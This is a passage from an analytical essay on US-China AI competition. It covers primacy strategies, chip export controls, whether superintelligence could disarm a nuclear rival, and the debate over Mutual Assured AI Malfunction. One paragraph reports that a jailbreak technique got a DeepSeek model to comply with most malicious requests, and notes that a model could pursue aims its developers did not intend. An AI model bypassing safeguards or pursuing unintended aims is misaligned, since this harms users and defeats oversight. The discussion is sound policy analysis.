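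Aschenbrenner also considers a safety treaty "fanciful", because each party would be too tempted by breakout, a sudden dash ahead in violation of the agreement. In the 1980s, the superpowers could agree to cut their nuclear forces because each would still have thousands of weapons, so a cheat who built a few more would gain little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a cheat could gain everything, and each side must assume that the other knows this. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) distrust treaties for a different reason. They argue that the rule of law would make Americans comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own side did not, much as Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles. Their argument depends on the two countries' regimes, so it is not a realist one, unlike Aschenbrenner's point about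 breakout, which would still hold if the United States and China changed places.

Aschenbrenner also cares about regime type. He fears that a dictator with a perfectly obedient robotic army and police force could rule without any risk of a coup or rebellion. He prefers democracies because, he says, he does not know what the right values are and so wants to preserve a system in which people can disagree and correct their mistakes.

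An advocate of primacy can reach the conclusion without being certain of any of the premises. A country that races will have spent too much on data centres if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, while a country that waits may never recover if AI turns out to be decisive. A government that compares only these two mistakes will race. Like Nicholson's memorandum on the Seistan railway, this comparison leaves out a possible outcome, in this case that racing itself causes a disaster. Aschenbrenner does consider that possibility, and answers that a large lead would give the leading country time to make its systems safe.

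### The entente strategy and official policy

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a version with more room for bargaining in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente strategy", a name he took from a then-forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting military superiority as a stick and the benefits of AI as a carrot, offering them to any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. The offer would somewhat resemble the Atoms for Peace programme, under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology. The coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated and would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain.

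Under the entente strategy, an adversary that gave up competing would have to trust the coalition to keep its promises for as long as the coalition stayed stronger. Realists of both kinds doubt that great powers will accept this. Balance-of-power theory predicts that China would build up its own strength and look for allies. Amodei would presumably reply that the coalition's lead might be too large for anyone to balance against, but then the strategy depends on something close to a decisive strategic advantage after all. The physicist Max Tegmark raised a broader objection in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that the strategy harms American national security whatever one's political preferences.

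In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, brought the idea of a national race to AGI to Congress. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted the government to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's annual report, according to the news site MeriTalk.

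The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains, and added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first half describes AGI as most people use the term, and the second describes superintelligence. The difference matters for a crash programme because a country could achieve the first and still be some way from any decisive advantage. The Manhattan Project had a clearer goal, since its physicists knew roughly what a bomb would do.

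President Trump made primacy in AI an official aim in July 2025. His opening statement to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), headed "Winning the Race", said that AI could reshape the global balance of power and called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". These are realist terms, though a defensive realist would think the goal self-defeating. The plan itself was more commercial than the statement. Dodge and Hochberg, who favour a harder line, complained that it mentions China twice and lacks any geopolitical perspective.

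The Action Plan also combined two strategies that fit together badly. MeriTalk reported that one of its main goals was to sell allies "full-stack" packages of American hardware, models, software, applications and standards. Another, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, was to enforce export controls on chips more strictly and close loopholes in the controls on chipmaking equipment. The plan could include both because it treated allies and adversaries differently, but the administration was already deciding to sell chips to China as well.

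### Withholding chips or spreading them

The people who want America to win disagree about what winning means. Some think the country with the most capable AI will dominate the others, so they want to keep advanced chips away from China. Others think winning is about market share. David Sacks, who became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", as Transformer reports. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said that events had effectively proved it wrong. If nobody is about to reach AGI, there is less reason to give up billions of dollars in sales to stop China from reaching it first.

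| | Withholding chips | Spreading chips |
|---|---|---|
| **What AI is like** | A strategic weapon, or research that speeds itself up | A general-purpose technology |
| **What winning means** | Having far more capable models than China | Having most of the world build on American products |
| **What a sale to China does** | Supplies the input that Chinese developers most lack | Keeps Chinese developers dependent on American companies |
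| **How the policy could fail** | China makes its own chips or evades the controls | China buys American chips only until it can replace them |

Some advocates of withholding chips reject the idea that the race has a finish line. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, describes a continuing contest over models, adoption, global sales and political stability. But Anthropic considers model capability the most important of these, and thinks that an advantage in chips compounds, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so find more ways to use its chips efficiently. It estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and thought that with tighter controls the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cited a forecast that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4 per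 cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027.

Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology. Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for the United States to give China a reason to develop its own. This argument depends on lock-in. Developers who have built their products around one company's chips and software find it expensive to switch, which gives that company influence and may give its government leverage. That leverage is useful only if the government is prepared to cut off supplies later, and a Chinese official who understands this will treat American chips as a stopgap.

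Both companies have an obvious commercial interest, since Nvidia wants to sell to China and Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that controls hold back. Those interests do not settle who is right about the chips. DeepSeek, the most cited case, does not settle it either. In January 2025, the Chinese company released R1, a model roughly competitive with OpenAI's and much more efficient. Phenomenal World concluded that the controls had failed either way. If DeepSeek had obeyed them, Chinese innovation did not depend on American chips, and if it had used smuggled chips, the controls did not work. But controls can also slow a rival without stopping it. Anthropic cites executives at leading Chinese laboratories who call the chip shortage a chief constraint on their progress, which suggests that the controls did slow them.

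American policy swung between the two positions. In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. A month earlier, it had stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit within Biden's limits and that was particularly useful for running trained models. It let the sales resume in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied Trump. Security experts and officials from Trump's first term protested that the decision endangered America's military and economic lead.

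The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then said on television that the United States would sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World, the remark so angered officials in China, where people remember the opium trade, that they told developers not to buy the H20. A few weeks later, China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether. The episode counts against the case for spreading chips, at least to China, because the Chinese government saw that the sales were meant to create dependence and rejected them. It is weaker evidence about countries that cannot make their own advanced chips.

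Trump went further in December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. Nvidia's newer chips remained off limits. The H200 is an improved version of the H100, which Biden's officials had hurried to keep out of China in 2022. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

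In an essay published in June 2026, Amodei objected to treating AI as a matter of trade policy. He compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He wanted democracies to share chips freely with one another while denying them to adversaries, and called two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described his position as Cold War logic applied to AI. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a retrospective on the forecasts in *Situational Awareness*, found that looser export controls differed from the security response Aschenbrenner had expected.

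Also in June, a commission whose members included employees of both Nvidia and Anthropic published a plan that avoided the dispute. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) recommends "calibrated export controls", but its executive summary does not specify which chips they should cover. The commissioners, who also came from Google, Microsoft, Meta and other companies, thought a strategy focused only on the most advanced models would be insufficient. They gave adoption equal priority, said that competing effectively requires public trust, and proposed a national scorecard for measuring progress. The plan seeks primacy, but a government could follow most of it whether or not superintelligence is near.

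### Could superintelligence disarm a nuclear rival?

The claim that superintelligence would be decisive is hardest to defend when the rival has nuclear weapons, as China does. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader in AI could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines. Swarms of mouse-sized drones could cross the border and sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each surviving missile. He adds that a superintelligence might find methods nobody has yet imagined.

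James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in Kreps and colleagues that even enormous economic growth from AI is unlikely to let a country conquer a nuclear-armed state. He starts from Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting risk. The weaker side may bid higher because it cares more about the outcome.

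To escape this situation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time, through thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Suppose the target has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker's chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, and on average two weapons survive. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance for each weapon, the chance of destroying them all is only 82 per cent. The attacker would also have no reliable way of knowing which figure was right.

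But the outcomes might not be independent, because a cyberattack on a shared command system could disable every weapon at once. Fearon answers that states already keep these systems largely separate from outside networks and could separate them more thoroughly. They could also use printed tables of random codes to protect the remaining radio links. If an attack got through, its effects would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

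A state that feared a first strike could take many other countermeasures, several of which need no advanced AI. It could multiply decoys, which, as Edward Geist of RAND has argued, can make combining sensor data as hard as the defender likes. It could put missile submarines in large lakes such as Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of foreign navies. It could get around even a perfect missile shield, for instance by smuggling small bombs into the enemy's country along drug-trafficking routes. Fearon points out that Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

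Aschenbrenner's best reply is that a rival may have no time to build submarines or hide bombs if superintelligence gives its owner new weapons within months. This is a serious objection for a state with a small or badly protected arsenal. But states can see the danger coming and start early, and some of the measures, such as decoys and better separation of networks, are fairly ordinary. Others would make the world more dangerous, because hidden bombs can be lost and a missile that needs no contact after launch cannot be recalled. Fearon accepts that restoring deterrence in these ways would be costly and risky.

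The claim about unimaginable methods is harder to test. Fearon compares it to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. He concedes that he does not know what a defender could do if AI can do anything that physics permits, including controlling the minds of foreign leaders. But he doubts that racing would make sense in that case, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers.

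If Fearon is right, the comparison with the Gulf War fits opponents without nuclear weapons but not China. A lead in AI could still matter a great deal. He thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, although he guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, since attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground. These are good reasons for a state to avoid falling behind, but weaker reasons to accept extreme risks to finish first.

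Leaders may act on the stronger claim even if it is false. Karl Mueller, in the same collection from Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe, so fear of a first strike could lead to a preventive attack even if such a strike is impossible. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when states are unsure what their rivals have, and that faster and more open development might shorten it. Her conclusion partly supports racing. Advocates of primacy can accept the speed, but openness conflicts with their advice to lock down the laboratories.

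### Would a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner argues that a country could use a lead in AI to make time for safety work. He expects serious problems in controlling systems much smarter than people, and thinks a developer might need to pause for six months at a critical point or move much of its computing power to alignment research. A country 24 months ahead could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but a country two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it would probably not pause. Anthropic similarly argues that close competition would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate.

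Anthropic also gives evidence that it matters who leads. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In tests by a US government centre, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are evidence of a large difference in protection against misuse, but much weaker evidence about alignment, the problem Aschenbrenner wants the extra time for, because a model can refuse to help criminals and still pursue aims its developers did not intend.

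Measuring the lead by country also overlooks competition within each country. The United States has several leading laboratories, and one that is two years ahead of its Chinese competitors may be only weeks ahead of another American laboratory. If it pauses alone, it will fall behind its American rival. Brundage says that companies are already cutting corners on safety under commercial pressure, and that their relative positions change within weeks or months. To use a national lead to slow down, the government would therefore have to make all the laboratories slow down together or take them over. According to Dubach, Aschenbrenner proposed a government takeover.

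There is little sign that a government would do either. When the US-China commission called for its Manhattan Project, Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) reported broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, and little intention in Congress or the administration to regulate AI. The Action Plan, published while American companies were ahead, sought to remove regulatory barriers and discourage states from passing their own rules. A government that pursues Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead would also never reach a point where it was willing to give some of that lead up. Dodge and Hochberg say openly that the United States should go as quickly as possible.

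Some advocates of primacy may mean what they say about using a lead to slow down. Amodei, who had argued for years that democracies should stay ahead, called in 2026 for a slowdown at the leading laboratories. But a chief executive cannot commit a government, and a government has other uses for a lead, such as military advantage over China. It would also have to know how large the lead was. China has its own version of the secrecy that protects American models from theft, and officials who are unsure how close their rival is will tend to slow down less than the lead would allow.

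Aschenbrenner hopes to end the race with a bargain. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits of superintelligence if China accepted rules on safety and the spread of dangerous weapons. China would receive this offer when it had the most to fear and the least time to act. Aschenbrenner himself expects the losing side to have a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centres while it still can.

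## The case for deterrence and arms control between rivals

Aschenbrenner saw the trailing side's incentive to disable the leader's data centres as a danger for the leader to manage. Other analysts have built a strategy on that incentive. They accept that the great powers will compete over AI, doubt that either side can win safely, and want to keep the competition stable through threats, agreed limits or both. They draw much of their thinking from nuclear deterrence and the arms controllers of 1960. Some had earlier argued for an American lead.

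### Pledges without a ban

The NSCAI wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, but it also looked for ways to make military AI less dangerous. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human orders. They thought well-tested weapons could comply with the laws of war if a human commander or operator authorized their use, and that a treaty would restrain only one side. In the draft report, they wrote that commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones" (quoted in Klare, 2021, *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*).

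Yet the commissioners proposed that the United States publicly affirm that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to make the same commitment. They also wanted Washington to discuss AI's effects on crisis stability in its existing strategic talks with Russia, and to start similar talks with China, which had resisted such talks for nearly a decade. They admitted that nobody could verify a pledge about nuclear launch. Nobody could yet verify limits on AI-enabled weapons either, so the commissioners asked the Defense and Energy Departments to look for ways to show a rival that a weapon works as intended without revealing its secrets.

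The commissioners doubted Russian and Chinese promises but still saw value in a pledge about nuclear launch, because a government has less reason to automate its own launch decisions if it is confident that others are not automating theirs. They called this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but it is a stag hunt, because each state is content to hold back as long as the others do. Autonomous drones are different because an army may want them whatever its enemy does. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager 2022) makes a similar point about older treaties, which is that states found it easier to ban chemical and biological weapons partly because some powerful countries thought they had more effective weapons. The commission could therefore consistently distrust promises about drones and seek one about nuclear launch, although it conceded that leaders who trust machines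 more than their own officers might automate launch anyway.

In November 2020, the Arms Control Association arranged an informal discussion between experts and representatives of the NSCAI. The experts warned that if commanders on both sides relied on AI, a battle could escalate faster than anyone could understand it. They asked for human control over nuclear decisions, automatic "tripwires" against escalation, and talks with Russia and China. Klare, writing in the association's own magazine, reports that the commission adopted all of these ideas in some form in its recommendations on nuclear risk.

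A pledge that humans will make launch decisions covers only some of the danger. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) also considers how AI could change the nuclear balance and how AI-enabled conventional forces could become entangled with nuclear ones. Even within nuclear command, a president could personally order a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles. The NSCAI wanted AI to help with early warning, so its pledge would leave that risk in place.

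### Kissinger and Allison's proposal

Henry Kissinger made his last major argument about AI in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023, the month before he died. He wrote it with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who had written a well-known study of the Cuban missile crisis. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) begins with the realist claim that no great power has ever given up a new technology while fearing that a competitor might use it to threaten its survival. They therefore dismissed Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI and Gary Marcus's proposal for a global governing body, arguing that each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty.

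Advocates of deterrence and arms control thought the Cold War showed that enemies can share interests. Neither superpower wanted nuclear weapons to spread to other states, and each wanted the other to guard its weapons against terrorists and rogue officers. Both also learned that they could not win a nuclear war. In 1962, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union might kill 62 million Americans in retaliation even after a successful American first strike.

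Kissinger and Allison acknowledged three large differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments developed the bomb. AI is digital, so inspectors cannot count it as they counted missiles, and it is advancing too quickly for negotiations that take decades. But they saw an opportunity, because only the United States and China could train the most advanced models. They urged Presidents Biden and Xi to discuss the dangers privately at a summit in San Francisco that November and to appoint a joint advisory group of scientists. They proposed that later, formal negotiations create an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities.

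The plan's first steps are modest enough for rivals to take without much trust, but the later ones are harder. Kissinger and Allison do not explain what an AI agency would inspect, though they had just argued that AI is difficult to observe. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* points out that Washington would also be in the politically difficult position of asking Beijing to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while using export controls to stop its spread to China. During the Cold War, by contrast, the superpowers both already had large nuclear arsenals when they cooperated to stop the weapons from spreading to third countries.

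### How far the nuclear analogy goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons for AI governance. Some study the years when scientists first realized that an atomic bomb was possible. Others apply nuclear ideas to strategy between rival powers, international institutions, or the domestic regulation of dangerous industries.

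These scholars largely agree on how AI differs from nuclear weapons. AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a narrow class of military technology, so most of them do not regard the competition over AI as a whole as an arms race. Software is also harder to monitor than uranium, companies play a much larger part in AI, and no event has alarmed governments about AI as Hiroshima did about the bomb. Many therefore criticize the idea of an IAEA for AI. Some propose controlling advanced chips instead, since chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. But chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and once somebody releases a trained model, others can copy it.

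The Baruch Plan of 1946 is the most instructive failure. A committee chaired by Dean Acheson proposed making a United Nations authority the sole owner of atomic weapons. The United States would hand over its bombs and share its secrets, and no country could make its own. The Soviet Union rejected the plan when Bernard Baruch presented it. According to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, included in Hatz's review, the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Trager emphasizes the Soviets' refusal to accept strict monitoring and sanctions.

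These explanations are compatible, and both suggest that the bargains Aschenbrenner and Amodei proposed would be hard to reach, since they also ask the weaker side to trust the leader. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that states will reach a similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI means. Trager says more bluntly that arms control generally "does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". He suggests letting a few states keep autonomous weapons and giving security guarantees to those that go without.

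Hatz concludes that the analogy is still useful because it provides precise concepts for discussing deterrence and stability, reminds people that governments once seriously considered radical ideas such as international ownership of the bomb, and offers warnings, including one about relying on secrecy. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found that Soviet spies learned key ideas from the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security. He argued that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build powerful systems, since rivals would be close behind. His finding is evidence against the hope that a lead will give developers time for safety work.

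The choice of works partly explains Hatz's favourable conclusion. The review excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations for AI. Scholars who see few lessons for AI in nuclear history are less likely to have written works that met these criteria.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published in March 2025, was the most ambitious adaptation of nuclear strategy to AI. It proposed that states threaten sabotage to deter one another from trying to dominate through AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organization. Eric Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems. The three rejected a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, like the one the US-China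 commission had called for four months earlier, because the plan assumed that rivals would tolerate it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous chips and models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. The form of deterrence it proposes is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

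According to the argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence is in danger whether or not the rival can control the system. If the rival keeps control, it may be able to dominate everybody else. If it loses control, the system may endanger every country. The first state would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait. It probably can, because the most advanced AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide or defend. The rival can foresee this, and should therefore decide not to make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. They were more cautious in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they expected it to become the default as nations recognised the possibility.

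For this to work, each side must observe the other's AI projects well enough to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary development. Spies can provide some of this information, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, whose members allowed one another to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory.

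Each side must also have threats it can make. These start with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, then to military strikes on data centres, and in the worst case to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest gives the other side a chance to back down. Leaders must believe that the threat is real, that sabotage could stop a project in time, and that they will be safe from sabotage if they show restraint.

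| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **Act to deter** | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through superintelligence |
| **Threat** | Destruction of the attacker's country | Sabotage of the AI project, with wider attacks as a last resort |
| **Timing of the response** | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| **What must stay vulnerable** | Cities | Data centres |
| **What a state must detect** | A missile launch | Progress inside a rival's laboratories |

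Nuclear deterrence and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) both depend on vulnerability. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences so that neither superpower could expect to escape retaliation, and Hendrycks and colleagues use it as a precedent for keeping AI projects exposed. But a city is not a threat to a rival, so the rival has no reason to destroy it in peacetime. Under MAIM, the exposed target is the data centre, which is the source of the danger, so a frightened rival has a reason to attack first.

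MAIM is realist in a way that much of the NSCAI's report was not, because its reasoning applies equally to the United States and China. An American who accepts it must also accept that China would have grounds to sabotage an American project.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

David Abecassis examined MAIM in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose co-founder Yudkowsky had called in 2023 for an international halt to frontier AI, with countries willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. Abecassis therefore had no objection in principle to enforcing limits by force. He listed seven conditions for successful deterrence:

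1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing a red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. It has the means to carry out its threat.
5. It has the will to do so.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the other side expects to gain.
7. The other side responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis thought the lack of a clear red line was MAIM's main problem. Hendrycks had suggested drawing it at the point where thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. He expected this process to take months, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it. Abecassis replied that it might go faster, and that waiting until then would leave almost no margin for error. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. Drawing the line earlier is also difficult,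 because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too, and developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.

A blurred red line can still deter. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO's borders. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead NATO to shoot one down, but it is more careful than it would be if NATO never shot any down. This is a good answer to the demand for precise red lines, but it is less help to a government that has to decide, from incomplete intelligence, whether the moment to attack has come.

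AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to follow one another's progress than MAIM's supporters admit. Inspections could help, but Abecassis saw this argument as circular, because a state would have to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections but would need the inspections to know when sabotage was justified. The three-part strategy also contains a tension. Better security at American laboratories would keep models away from terrorists, but it would also make it harder for China to see what the laboratories were doing. Delaney notes that MAIM's supporters might therefore want less than the highest level of cybersecurity.

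Sabotage might not stop a determined state either. Peter Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the target could rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere or put its computers underground. Abecassis points to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme but probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games he observed, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both continued more slowly.

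Delay may be enough if a state only wants to prevent its rival from getting far ahead, since it can use the time to catch up. The threat of delay is a weak deterrent against a rival that expects to win everything. Suppose a state that races would gain *G* if it succeeds and lose *C* if it is sabotaged, and that holding back is worth zero. If sabotage succeeds with probability *q*, racing is worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qC* on average, so the threat deters only when *q* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *C*). If the gain is nine times the loss, sabotage has to work more than 90 per cent of the time.

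A state can lower that threshold by making *C* larger, but this means threatening more than the AI project. Strategists would call this a change from deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which makes the actor regret it. Abecassis considers punishment much more likely to lead to uncontrolled escalation. He accepts that cautious leaders might hold back even when the average outcome favours racing, but thinks fear of a rival could instead make them reckless.

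The target can also make threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States suggested in a 2018 review of nuclear policy that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. A supporter of MAIM replied to their article online that large AI projects are still concentrated enough for states to cripple, and that governments could agree to keep them that way. So MAIM may start with favourable conditions but need an arms control agreement to preserve them.

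### Would it keep the peace?

MAIM might deter some projects and still make war more likely. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, were among its first critics. Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND researchers, restated their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's country without using nuclear weapons. Because nobody would know when the critical moment had arrived, each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM requires each side to be ready to strike first.

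Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that norms about attacking AI projects would adapt to strategic realities. To the charge that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive", they answered that the description better fits a bid for total dominance, and that a state threatening to stop such a bid is defending itself and the balance of power. This is a reasonable defence of the state that feels threatened. It does much less to prevent a crisis because, as in Herz's security dilemma, the other state may believe that it is building a useful technology and has done nothing to deserve an attack.

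In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three ways the race for AGI could lead to a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later, and judged the probability low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. If they are right, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) addresses the less likely kind of attack.

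Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the argument for MAIM. He put the chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at about 70 per cent. If China did expect this, he gave a 60 per cent chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these figures give about a 25 per cent chance that all three steps occur. The estimate is rough, partly because the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate. Even so, a 25 per cent chance gives governments reason to prepare for MAIM, though not to depend on it.

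### Stability without sabotage

Abecassis would keep the threats but move the red line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Foreign governments could monitor these more easily than a model's abilities. But states would have to give up some benefits of advanced AI, since the aim would be to prevent its development altogether instead of managing competition over it.

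Mazarr would replace the threats with a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society for AI-assisted attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prefer resilience to an all-out race. The idea resembles the Cold War practice of protecting missiles so that nobody needed to fire them in a hurry.

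Mazarr's plan depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so that no single moment gives one country control. If progress is sudden, the plan's promises not to attack will be hardest to keep when they matter most. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes protection, threats of retaliation and reassurance as ways to avert an attack on AGI development. Hardening data centres without also reassuring a rival could alarm it, because it could not tell from outside whether a buried data centre protected hospital records or a bid for dominance.

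Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two political scientists writing in the same collection, start from the difficulty of telling harmless AI from dangerous AI. They think AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military systems are often functionally identical and governments use them throughout the economy. Inspectors would therefore have to examine a country's military and commercial secrets. Traditional arms control worked better for nuclear technology because that technology had a narrow range of uses and needed visible facilities.

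One proposal is for leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" to make military AI recognizable. Its members would set and enforce common standards, such as watermarks that others could verify, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, because governments might pay more for approved products and shut unapproved ones out of valuable markets. In Jervis's terms, the cartel would try to move AI from a world in which offensive and defensive arms look alike to one in which observers can tell them apart.

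The cartel would let states keep AI, and its members could begin without a universal treaty. But countries outside it might see it as a way for the leading powers to keep their advantage, as many have seen the nuclear order. It is also better suited to drones and command systems than to superintelligence, because a government can put a distinctive chip in a missile, but a model that can design both medicines and weapons has no separate military version to mark.

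## The case that the race story is a political construction

The arguments for primacy, deterrence and arms control all start from a contest between the United States and China over AI. Some scholars and journalists question this premise. They argue that politicians, companies and analysts helped create the contest by describing AI as a race, and that many of those who spread this description stood to gain from it.

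### How an issue becomes a threat

Most of these critics use securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In securitization, speakers present an issue as a security threat and so justify exceptional measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, break it into five elements: a speaker, something the speaker wants to protect, a threat to its survival, an audience, and measures that go beyond ordinary politics.

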